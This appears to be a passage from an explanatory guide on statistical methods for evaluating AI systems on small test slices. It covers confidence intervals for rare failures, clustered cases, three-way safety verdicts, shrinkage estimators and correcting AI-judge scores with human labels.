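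The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent cases approximately follows a bell curve. When failures are rare, twelve cases are too few for this approximation to be accurate. If the true failure rate is 10%, 28% of samples of 12 contain no failures, and each produces a useless interval from 0% to 0%. Overall, the interval contains the true rate in only 71% of samples instead of 95%.

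### Three better intervals

Wilson's method asks which true rates are compatible with the observed one, and calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed rate. With z = 1.96, this gives

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4).

For 0 failures, the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which is 3.84/15.84 = 24.2% for 12 cases.

The Clopper-Pearson method uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its upper limit U is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur in only 2.5% of samples:

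Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed over i from 0 to k.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The lower limit is the failure rate at which 2.5% of samples would have k or more failures, or zero if k is 0. For 0 of 12, the equation for U becomes (1 − U)¹² = 0.025, so U is 26.5%.

The Bayesian method, based on the beta-binomial model, starts with a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluator believes about the failure rate before the test. If the prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the distribution after observing k failures in n cases is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). The 95% interval runs from the 2.5% point of this distribution to the 97.5% point. Unlike a confidence interval, it contains the true rate with 95% probability, provided the prior is right.

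| Method | 0 failures in 12 | 2 failures in 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0% to 0% | −4.4% to 37.8% |
| Wilson | 0% to 24.2% | 4.7% to 44.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 26.5% | 2.1% to 48.4% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.2% to 24.7% | 5.0% to 45.4% |

The last three methods roughly agree. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage, and its intervals are usually wider than necessary as a result.

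Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on simulated language-model evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed cases many times, also gave intervals that were too narrow. Wilson's method and the Bayesian method came close to the intended coverage at every size.

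The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because its prior matches the way the accuracies were drawn. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated it with other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones. They accept that the usual formula works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but point out that a large benchmark often consists of small sub-tasks, and its total size doesn't make the formula valid for each of them. Nor does it make the formula valid for a small slice.

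The choice of prior matters most when there are no failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can then lead to conflicting conclusions. With 0 failures in 12 cases, the uniform prior puts 95% of the probability below a failure rate of 20.6%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts it below 14.5%. An evaluator who uses a Bayesian interval should therefore fix the prior in the analysis plan. Wilson's method is a good default for a single slice because it needs no prior.

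### Zero failures and the rule of three

After a clean run, people usually want to know how high the failure rate could still be. This takes only an upper limit, so the whole 5% chance of error can go on one side. The limit is the rate p at which a clean run would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system passes all 12 cases in a slice, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 22%. A system that fails more than one time in five could therefore still pass all 12.

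Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the shortcut is p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, provided they have more than 30 patients. With 12 cases the rule gives 25%, which is slightly too high.

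An evaluator can rearrange the formula to find how many cases without failures are needed to show that the failure rate is below a limit. The limits here are those of the medication assistant.

| Limit | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% (needless referrals) | 29 |
| 2% (advice about the wrong medicine) | 149 |
| 1% (unsafe answers) | 299 |
| 0.5% (overdoses not sent to urgent help) | 598 |

These numbers are minimums because they assume no failures. If one failure occurs, the evaluator needs 473 cases instead of 299 to show that the failure rate is below 1%. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure, so a service that tests just 299 cases will often fail to confirm that such a system meets the limit.

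The upper limit isn't an estimate of the failure rate. An upper limit of 22% after 12 cases with no failures doesn't mean that the system fails 22% of the time. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, notes that the rule of three can make side effects nobody observed in trials look more common than they are.

The result also depends on how well the evaluators recognise failures. When a study reports no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. If the pharmacists who check the assistant's answers notice only half of the unsafe ones, finding none in 300 cases limits the true rate to about 2% rather than 1%.

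### When cases are not independent

All these formulas assume that cases are independent, which 200 calls from ten taxi drivers would not be. Test cases also often come in related groups, such as several questions about one text or one question in ten languages.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such data. The ordinary standard error treats every question as independent. The clustered version adds a term for each pair of questions in the same family:

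SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same family and s̄ is the average score. If the scores in a family tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In Miller's tests with Anthropic models, it was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, which has fewer. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, found ratios of about 1.4 to 2.1 in simulations.

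Another way to express the loss is the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give the same precision:

n(effective) = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is the average number of cases per family, and ρ measures how similar results are within a family, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, the taxi drivers' 200 calls provide about as much information as 200/2.9 ≈ 69 independent calls.

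The value of ρ varies greatly between tests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, which turns each school maths problem into many variants, and found a ρ of about 0.74 for variants of the same template. With one problem from each of 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across repeated draws was 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it rose to 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. By the formula, those 100 problems give only about as much information as 13 independent ones. For programming tasks from the same software project, ρ was much lower, at around 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

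Repeated runs of one prompt are also a family. Miller considers prompts that range evenly from impossible to trivial for the model, which corresponds to ρ = 1/3. Running 12 such prompts ten times each gives 120 answers but an effective sample size of only 30, and more repeats can't raise it above 36. If evaluators run 12 prompts 25 times each and get 300 answers without a failure, they still can't claim a failure rate below 1%. The system may fail every time on one prompt in ten, and these 12 may not include such a prompt.

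*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of harmful responses, which matters more to users, can't be calculated from the published numbers.

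Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent cases. The effective size is a good rough guide to how much information is missing, but a model in which each family has its own failure rate is better for calculating the interval. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model of this kind had the right coverage for small clustered datasets, while clustered standard errors were still too small.

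Neither method helps if the whole slice comes from one source, because the data then contain no information about how much sources differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark, and widens the interval accordingly. In the tests on maths variants, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98%.

### An audit with 12 cases

Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, show how little an audit can conclude from a small slice. They examined MTikGuard, a published system that flags TikTok videos as unsuitable for children. The original training table was not public, so they rebuilt the system from its description. They then compared its mistakes by video language on a test set of 790 clips.

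A language detector classified 482 clips as Vietnamese and 234 as English, and could not confidently classify the other 74. The researchers kept these 74 as an "unknown" group because leaving them out could have hidden a disparity. But a false positive is a harmless clip that the system flags, and only 12 of the 200 harmless clips were in the unknown group.

| Language | Harmless clips | Wrongly flagged | False-positive rate | 95% interval (Wilson) |
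|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 142 | 14 | 9.9% | 6.0% to 15.9% |
| English | 46 | 4 | 8.7% | 3.4% to 20.3% |
| Unknown | 12 | 2 | 16.7% | 4.7% to 44.8% |

The unknown group's rate was about 8 points higher than the English group's. The researchers had decided to count a gap as real only if it was at least 5 points and statistically significant. Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of 0.59, so this gap was not significant. None of the other comparisons between languages was significant either.

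This result was very likely, because the test would have had only about an 11% chance of detecting the gap if the observed rates were the true ones. The comparison with English would have reached 80% power only if the unknown group's false-positive rate had been around 45% to 50%, a gap of 36 to 41 points. Even the comparison of Vietnamese with English would have required a false-positive rate of about 27% to 30% for Vietnamese. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting the observed gap of 8 points would take about 270 harmless clips in each group.

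The system missed none of the 62 harmful clips in the unknown group, compared with 4.7% of the harmful Vietnamese clips. The Wilson interval for 0 of 62 runs up to 5.8%, so the unknown group could easily have the same miss rate as the Vietnamese group.

Subasi and Chudziak then looked for differences at an earlier stage, where they could use every clip instead of only the harmless ones. The system reads a limited number of word pieces from each video, and Vietnamese needs more pieces for the same number of characters. The typical Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text, compared with 76% for the typical English clip. The difference was narrowly significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.042).

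The researchers did not test whether a higher text limit would change any decisions. The missing text may make little difference, or it may cause unfair decisions that 200 harmless clips are too few to reveal. Measuring an earlier stage is still useful for small slices, because it can reveal a likely cause of harm when there are too few cases to measure the harm itself.

### Three verdicts

Evaluators need three possible verdicts for a slice with a preset limit. They can use the Clopper-Pearson method to calculate two one-sided 95% bounds, with 5% in each tail instead of 2.5%.

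- The slice **meets the limit** if the upper bound is below it.
- The slice **breaches the limit** if the lower bound is above it.
- Otherwise the result is **undetermined**.

If the cases are independent, a system that breaches the limit has at most a 5% chance of being declared safe, and one that meets it has at most a 5% chance of being declared unsafe. Here are some possible results for the medication assistant, which is allowed to give unsafe answers to at most 1% of questions about children's doses.

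| Unsafe answers | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 0% | 22.1% | Undetermined |
| 2 of 12 | 3.0% | 43.8% | Breaches the limit |
| 0 of 300 | 0% | 0.99% | Meets the limit |
| 3 of 300 | 0.3% | 2.6% | Undetermined |
| 9 of 300 | 1.6% | 5.2% | Breaches the limit |

Twelve cases can never show that the assistant meets a 1% limit on failures. Two failures among them are enough to show that it exceeds the limit, because if the true rate were 1%, two or more failures in 12 would happen only about 0.6% of the time. A small slice is therefore worth testing even when it can't prove that the system is safe.

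Many evaluations use only two verdicts and treat "no significant difference" as a pass. As the eight types of street noise showed, this rewards evaluators for using small slices. Some slices are so small that no result could be significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates where this "no-power" zone begins. If a system rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can show that it is at a disadvantage, even if the system rejects every one of them. In a group of 34, all the members would be rejected by chance 2.8% of the time (0.9³⁴), more than the 2.5% that a two-sided test allows on each side.

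A slice should pass only if there is evidence that its failure rate is low enough. In the moderation audit, a platform that accepted a false-positive rate of at most 10% would have to call all three language groups undetermined, including the Vietnamese group, which had 142 harmless clips.

### What to do with an undetermined slice

Slices shrink quickly when evaluators combine attributes. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used test data on 5,000 diabetes patients, including 2,689 women, 620 women over 80 and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Eight of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity had fewer than ten patients. Evaluators often drop or merge such groups, as many did with the COMPAS data, but they have other options.

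| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the slice out | Nobody misreads a noisy number | Readers don't learn that the group is untested |
| Merge it into "other" | The combined interval is narrower | A bad result can disappear in the average |
| Report it with an interval | Readers see both the result and the uncertainty | Some will notice only the percentage |
| Collect more cases | Can settle the question | Takes time and money, and may be impossible |
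| Restrict use | Protects people in the meantime | Withholds a service that may work well |

Leaving the slice out is the worst choice unless privacy requires it, because readers can't tell an untested group from one without problems. Merging it with other slices can be almost as misleading. If the medication assistant gives 3 unsafe answers in 12 Somali conversations and 3 in 288 conversations in four other languages, the combined rate for "other languages" is 2%. This hides the 25% rate in Somali, even though 3 failures in 12 are strong evidence of a problem.

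Evaluators should report at least the count and the interval. "0 of 12 failed; the true rate could be as high as 22%" is harder to misunderstand than "0% failures". Evaluators can also use data from similar slices to get a more precise estimate, but this requires extra assumptions.

If the evaluators collect more cases, these should be new prompts, because running the same 12 again adds little. They should also decide in advance how many to collect. Someone who adds cases in small batches and stops at the first favourable verdict has many chances to get one by luck.

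The health service could also launch the assistant without the untested use, for example by passing Somali questions about children's doses to a pharmacist with an interpreter. This is safer, but it burdens the people whose questions the evaluators failed to test properly. The service should therefore set a deadline for collecting the missing cases.

### How severity changes the choice

When a result is undetermined, the decision to launch should depend on how serious the possible harm is. If the assistant might refer too many people with harmless questions to a pharmacist, the service can reasonably launch it and count the referrals. If the assistant might give children dangerous doses, the service should wait or restrict its use until there is enough evidence.

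Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, turns this into a calculation. Let L be the cost of launching an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Launching is then justified only if the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1/L. A clean run of n independent cases multiplies those odds by

((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ,

where p₁ is the failure rate of an unsafe system and p₀ that of a safe one. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, 12 clean cases multiply the odds by 0.94. An evaluator who began with even odds would lower the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to about 48%. If an unsafe launch is ten times as costly as a delay, it takes 458 clean cases to justify launching. If it's a hundred times as costly, it takes 915.

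The harm assigned to each mistake and the starting odds are both judgements, and a real system's failure rate could take many values, not just two. The calculation is still useful because it requires evaluators to state how much worse they consider one mistake than the other. The harm from delay depends on what people would use instead. If Somali speakers can reach a pharmacist with an interpreter at any hour, waiting does them little harm, but it may do a lot if their only alternative is to guess.

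### Where privacy limits reporting

Results for small slices of real people can reveal private information. Suppose a hospital reports that its model wrongly classified two of its six Hispanic women over 80 as unlikely to be readmitted. Anyone who knows one of the six learns that there is at least a one-in-three chance that she was readmitted. If the hospital reports the same error for all six, readers learn that every one of them was readmitted. A common safeguard is to withhold counts below a minimum. The hospital may then have to withhold a second number, because readers could otherwise work out the missing one by subtracting the other groups from the total.

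This privacy risk justifies withholding the numbers, but not hiding that the slice exists or what was concluded about it. The hospital can still report that it had too few Hispanic women over 80 to tell, and show the full results to an auditor who is bound by confidentiality. Translators wrote the Somali questions for the test, so the questions contain no patient data and privacy is no reason to withhold the assistant's results on them.

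## Can a small slice borrow information from other slices?

Suppose a city council tests a chatbot on 30 kinds of question. The chatbot fails 12% of all the questions but gets 8 of the 20 about housing benefit wrong. The observed rate of 40% is a direct estimate, meaning it uses only outcomes from that slice. It is imprecise, with a range of 22% to 61% by Wilson's method.

The council can also use results from other kinds of question. If the true failure rates for most kinds lie between 0% and 25%, a true rate of 40% would be very unusual, so bad luck probably explains part of the result. Shrinkage formalises this reasoning by moving a noisy slice estimate toward a value predicted from other slices. Statisticians call this "borrowing strength".

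### The Fay-Herriot model

The standard way to do this comes from survey statistics, where a national survey may include only a few people from each town. Fay and Herriot published their model in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places. It has two parts:

direct estimate = true rate + sampling error

true rate = predicted rate + slice effect.

The predicted rate can be the overall average or the result of a regression on known properties of the slices. The slice effect is the amount by which a slice really differs from that prediction. The model assumes that both the sampling errors and the slice effects follow bell curves. The weight on the slice's own data is

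γ = between-slice variance/(between-slice variance + sampling variance),

and the modelled estimate is

γ × direct estimate + (1 − γ) × predicted rate.

For housing benefit, the sampling variance is 0.4 × 0.6/20 = 0.012. Suppose the between-slice variance is 0.004, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Then γ = 0.004/0.016 = 0.25, and the modelled estimate is

0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 12% = 19%.

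The more cases a slice has, the less the model changes its estimate.

| Failures | Direct estimate | Weight γ | Modelled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 0.08 | 14% |
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 0.63 | 30% |
| 200 of 500 | 40% | 0.89 | 37% |

The council has to estimate the between-slice variance from its results. Observed rates vary partly because the slices differ and partly by chance, so the council can calculate their total variance and subtract the amount expected from chance. In the earlier example, all 20 slices had a true failure rate of 10%, so their observed rates differed only by chance. The estimated between-slice variance would be near zero, and shrinkage would move every slice's estimate close to 10%, including that of the best slice, which had an observed rate of about 3%.

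### What the council gains and what it could miss

The standard error of the direct estimate is 11 points. Under the model, the remaining uncertainty is √(γ × sampling variance), or 5.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%, half as wide as the usual interval around the direct estimate.

Shrinkage reduces an estimate's variance but increases its bias. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so shrinkage makes estimates more accurate for slices whose true rate is near the predicted rate and less accurate for slices whose true rate is far from it. If we treat the weight and the sampling variance as fixed, the modelled estimate for housing benefit is more accurate on average than the direct one as long as the true rate is below about 26%. If the true rate is 40%, the typical error is 21 percentage points for the modelled estimate and 11 for the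 direct one.

Suppose the council sets a limit of 20% for every slice. If the true rate were exactly 20%, eight or more failures in 20 would happen about 3% of the time, so the slice breaches the limit under the rule for direct bounds. The modelled estimate of 19% is just under the limit. If the true rate is 40%, a council that published only the modelled estimate would hide the breach.

The result also depends on how the sampling variance is calculated. The calculation above used the slice's own failure rate. Using the overall rate of 12% instead lowers the sampling variance to 0.0053, raises γ to 0.43 and brings the modelled estimate to 24%, which is over the limit. When the variance is based on the slice's own rate, a slice with no failures gets a sampling variance of zero, so the model doesn't shrink its estimate at all. The usual confidence interval has the same flaw. The analysis plan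 should therefore specify how to calculate the variance.

### Structured regression

When a slice is an intersection of groups, its estimate can borrow from more than the overall average. An estimate for Hispanic women over 80, for example, can draw on results for other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. Herlihy and colleagues use this approach in a method they call structured regression.

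They start with the direct estimate for each group and fit a regression that predicts it from the group's properties. For the hospital data with 32 groups, the regression has a term for each race, age band and gender, and one for each of the 32 combinations. It also has seven terms for other facts about the group, such as the patients' average number of earlier hospital visits. The fit minimises

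Σ (predicted rate − direct estimate)²/sampling variance + λ × Σ |coefficient|.

The second sum penalizes large coefficients. If λ is zero, the regression reproduces the direct estimates exactly, because each combination has its own term. If λ is very large, every group gets the same estimate. The researchers choose a value in between by cross-validation, which means fitting the regression on part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

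To test the method, they trained a model to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They treated the model's performance on 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth, then repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 and used them to estimate its performance in each group on six metrics. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 cases in a sample. Structured regression was much more accurate than direct estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still had about the intended coverage on average across groups.

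Two older and simpler shrinkage methods, James-Stein and empirical Bayes, were about as accurate. (The empirical Bayes version uses the same weight γ as above.) Structured regression's main advantages are that it can include other facts about the groups and comes with a way to calculate confidence intervals.

The researchers also asked whether errors for intersecting groups can be explained by adding the separate effects of race and gender. They used 4,282 snippets of recordings from 105 speakers in the study of five commercial speech-recognition systems. When they treated every snippet as independent, they found evidence of an extra effect for particular combinations of race and gender. But after they averaged the errors across each speaker's snippets, the separate effects were enough to explain the results. They chose this second, more cautious conclusion, but noted that 105 speakers are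 too few to rule out an extra effect.

### SureMap

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, took a similar approach with a different kind of model. For groups defined by sex and age, they write the error rate as a sum:

error rate = common effect + effect of sex + effect of age + effect of the combination.

Each kind of effect has its own variance. If age matters a lot and sex hardly at all, the estimate for older women will rely mainly on data from other older people. With three attributes, the method needs eight variances. It chooses them with Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), which estimates the average squared error from the sample itself, so the evaluator does not have to set any cases aside.

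The method needs only each group's average, its number of cases and an estimate of the variance. Several customers of the same AI company can therefore pool their results without sharing individual records. Khodak and colleagues tested it on these data:

| Data | AI system | Slices |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital records | Predicts where patients go after a hospital stay | Race, sex and age |
| *Adult*, a census dataset | Llama 3 70B predicts whether people earn over $50,000 | Race, sex and age |
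| Common Voice recordings | Whisper Tiny transcribes speech | Sex and age |
| Census data from 50 US states and territories | A model trained in California predicts income | Race, sex and age in each |
| Common Voice in 20 clusters by topic | Whisper Tiny transcribes speech | Sex and age in each |

On the first two datasets, SureMap clearly beat the other methods, including structured regression. On the third, it did about as well as an older James-Stein-type method. The largest gains came from sharing results between customers. With a tenth of the census data, SureMap's error was about half that of direct estimates in a typical state, and it was lower in all but two of the 50 states and territories. For the speech clusters, SureMap's error was 2 to 3.5 times lower. But the researchers measured accuracy only for groups with at least 40 cases in the full data, so the results don't cover the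 rarest groups.

Most of the benefit came from the common effect and the effects of single attributes, but that won't always be true. For IBM's classifier in *Gender Shades*, adding the separate effects of gender and skin type gives a predicted error rate of about 19% for darker-skinned women, but the observed rate was 34.7%. SureMap has a term for such combinations but would still pull the estimate down if the group had very few cases.

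### Correcting an AI judge with a few human labels

An evaluator can also get more information from cases that nobody has labelled. An AI judge, a language model that grades another system's answers, can score thousands of conversations cheaply. Its scores may be biased, so the evaluator has people grade a random sample and measures how far the judge is off. The result is a prediction-powered estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the simplest version:

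estimate = judge's average score − judge's average error on the human-graded cases.

Suppose the judge marks 34% of 2,000 conversations as failures. In a separate random sample of 100, it marks 8 good conversations as failures and misses 2 real failures, so it overstates the failure rate by 6 points. Subtracting those 6 points from 34% gives an unbiased estimate of 28%.

This estimate is more precise than the human grades alone only if the judge is wrong rarely enough. Here the standard error is about 3.3 points, against 4.5 for the 100 human grades. But when failures are rare, a judge that is right 90% of the time can make the estimate less precise. If the true failure rate were 5% and the judge made the same ten mistakes, the standard error would be about 3.2 points, against 2.2 without the judge.

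A tuned version avoids most of this problem:

estimate = direct estimate + λ × (judge's average on all cases − judge's average on the human-graded cases).

If the judge rates the human-graded cases as unusually bad, the formula adjusts the estimate to compensate. It makes the full correction when λ = 1, and the judge's ratings have no effect when λ = 0. Kawano and colleagues calculate λ with a regression across all slices, so λ is near zero if the judge is useless.

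Both versions are still direct estimates, because each slice relies on its own human labels. The estimate for a slice with 12 labels remains imprecise unless the judge is very good.

### Two tests of the combined method

Kawano and colleagues combine the two ideas by calculating a tuned prediction-powered estimate for each slice and then applying the Fay-Herriot model to these estimates. The extra information can both correct the estimate within a slice and, as a slice average, help predict the value toward which the model shrinks that estimate. An extended version shares more information between slices in the same category, such as task types in one benchmark, than between slices in different categories.

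The first study estimated how accurately Microsoft's model phi-4 answered 34 types of task from five benchmarks. Phi-4's results on all 9,324 questions were already known, so every estimate could be compared with the truth. The study drew 100 random samples of 932 questions, about 27 for each task type. The estimates also used each question's difficulty, measured by how many earlier models had answered it correctly.

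The table adds one component at a time. The error is the root mean squared error in percentage points of accuracy.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 |
| Shrinkage toward a common average | 8.0 |
| Also correct each estimate for question difficulty | 7.2 |
| Also predict each task type's accuracy from its average difficulty | 6.1 |
| Also use the grouping into benchmarks | 5.9 |

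The full method reduced the error from 0.082 to 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1. Direct estimates needed twice as many questions to do slightly better, with an error of 0.056.

Pooling alone contributed very little, probably because phi-4's accuracy varied so widely between task types that the average was a poor guide to any one of them. The between-slice variance was large, so γ was close to 1 and the pooled estimates barely differed from the direct estimates. Shrinkage will probably help little when an evaluator has no information about how the slices differ.

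Weaker information helped less. When the researchers used a single earlier model's answers instead of question difficulty, the full method had an error of about 0.07. The untuned prediction-powered estimate had an error of about 0.106, which was worse than the direct estimate's. Two earlier models' answers predicted phi-4's about equally well on single questions, but their average scores were not equally helpful. An AI judge's accuracy on individual answers therefore does not by itself show how useful it will be for comparing slices.

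The second study used the PRISM conversations, which the same paper also used to show the danger of biased samples. The researchers treated the data as traffic from one service and divided 68,371 rated responses into 63 slices, one for each combination of 21 language models and 3 types of conversation. This time they sampled randomly, taking a tenth of the ratings, or about 108 per slice. They also had a small OpenAI model predict every rating, for about six dollars in total. The correlation between its predictions and people's ratings was only 0.40 for single responses but 0.93 for slice averages.

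In one sample analysed in detail, the quarter of slices with the least precise direct estimates had 95% intervals that averaged 15 points wide on the 100-point scale. The tuned correction reduced this average to 12 points, and the full model reduced it to 7. These slices also tended to have the lowest satisfaction, so precision improved where a company would most need it.

Some of this gain depended on unusually good data. Besides the judge's score, the best model used the length of each response and whether the user had chosen it over the alternatives. Most services show only one response, so they can't record such a choice. Across 100 samples, the best model that used only the judge's score reduced the error by 22%, compared with 39% for the model that also used length and user choice.

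In the benchmark study, the researchers also excluded one task type because phi-4 got every question right, and in each sample they ignored any task type whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong. The study therefore offers little guidance on slices with no observed failures, which are common in safety testing.

### What NIST recommends mixed models for

The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) covers a related kind of model and distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected performance on all questions of a similar kind, and is harder to estimate because the benchmark contains only some of them. Evaluators who test a slice with 12 questions usually want to know the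 system's generalized accuracy on that kind of question.

Generalized linear mixed models can estimate generalized accuracy. They can model the chance of a correct answer as a combination of the system's ability and the question's difficulty, with the difficulties treated as draws from a common distribution. The Fay-Herriot model also treats slice effects as draws from a common distribution. In tests with 22 language models on three benchmarks, mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than methods that don't use regression.

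Mixed models can also show where the variation comes from. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares two tasks on which a set of language models scored about 83% on average. On word problems about tables, the models answered the same question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On logic problems, their answers to the same question were more often inconsistent. Adding new questions would therefore improve precision more on the first task, while repeated runs would help more on the second.

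NIST calls mixed models "one promising approach" for measuring performance and uncertainty, but does not present them as a rule for adjusting the results of small slices. It also notes that they require more assumptions than simpler methods, though evaluators can check some of these against the data.

### Does shrinkage flatter poor slices?

Shrinking every slice's estimate toward the same average makes the worst slices look better and the best look worse. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased toward less disparity and could make a system look fairer than it is. In the speech-recognition data, direct estimates gave Black men the highest error rate and white women the lowest. Structured regression moved both estimates toward the middle, and moved them further when the researchers counted speakers instead of snippets.

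This does not necessarily make the results less accurate. Direct estimates tend to exaggerate the differences between slices, because the worst result is usually partly due to chance. But a method that is more accurate on average is of little use to an evaluator looking for dangerous slices if it fails on those slices.

Confidence intervals have the same problem. *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (2022) shows that intervals based on shrinkage can have the stated coverage on average across groups while covering unusual groups poorly. Its examples of such groups, which are probably the ones of greatest concern, include students with low test-taking ability and counties where homes have high levels of radon, a radioactive gas.

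For the council's chatbot, if the model's assumptions hold and every slice has a sampling variance of 0.012, average coverage is 95%, but a slice's coverage depends heavily on its true failure rate.

| True failure rate | Coverage of the modelled 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 12% (average) | over 99% |
| 18% | 99% |
| 25% | 64% |
| 31% | 10% |

Kawano and colleagues report average coverage of 93% to 96% for their methods in the two studies. These averages are good, but coverage could still be much lower in a few slices.

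*Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (2016) describes a method, called FAB, for building confidence intervals that use information from other groups but keep the stated coverage for each group. If the assumptions about how groups vary are wrong, the intervals may be wider than necessary, but the coverage stays the same. The method is designed for estimates that follow a bell curve, so it is less reliable for a slice with only a dozen answers marked right or wrong.

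### How to use modelled estimates safely

The simplest protection is to publish the direct and modelled estimates side by side. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, the study of critical-care patients, used shrinkage only as a secondary analysis for small groups. Readers who see both the direct estimate of 40% for housing benefit and the modelled estimate of 19% will realise that the modelled one depends heavily on the other slices.

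The analysis plan should also state which decisions rest on the direct estimate and which on the modelled one. For a slice with a safety limit, a sensible rule is that a modelled estimate can flag a possible breach but can never clear one shown by the direct result. The housing-benefit slice would then remain in breach, because its direct result is strong enough on its own. The council could still use the modelled estimates to rank the slices or to decide where to collect more cases. This rule will sometimes hold back a slice whose direct result was bad only by chance, but more testing can correct that mistake.

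Evaluators can also choose a better value to shrink toward. Suppose the chatbot fails on about 30% of questions that require a calculation. Housing benefit questions require one, so 30% is a better prediction for that slice than the overall rate of 12%.

| Estimate for housing benefit | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (Wilson interval) | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| Shrunk toward all questions | 19% | 8% to 30% |
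| Shrunk toward questions with calculations | 33% | 22% to 43% |

The last row uses the same between-slice variance as the second, but in practice a good predictor leaves less unexplained variation between slices, so the model would give it even more weight. Evaluators can use the risk map to find suitable predictors, such as the need for a calculation or the amount of training text in a language. They should list their choices in the analysis plan.

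The amount of shrinkage can differ between predictors. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) addresses a similar problem in school testing. The US national assessment does not publish average scores for groups with fewer than 62 students, so small groups in many states have no published average. The paper's method estimates how much each predictor's effect varies from area to area, then borrows heavily for predictors whose effects are similar everywhere and only a little for those whose effects differ.

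Researchers also need to check a model against data. Kawano and colleagues divide the labelled cases into five parts, fit each model on four and compare its estimates with the direct estimates from the fifth. Because those direct estimates are noisy too, the simple version of the check overstated the chosen model's error fourfold. Their corrected version overstated it by only 7%. The check matters because the best model depended on the information available. Grouping the slices by language model improved the estimates when they used only the judge's score, but made them worse once they added the other facts about each response.

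This check also has a weakness, because it averages errors over all slices. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, warn that a model tuned to predict best on average can hide errors in a small subgroup. For data from several sites, such as hospitals, they recommend reporting the worst site's performance as well as the average, and showing how the results change under other assumptions about what the sites have in common. For the council, this could mean publishing all three rows of the table above.

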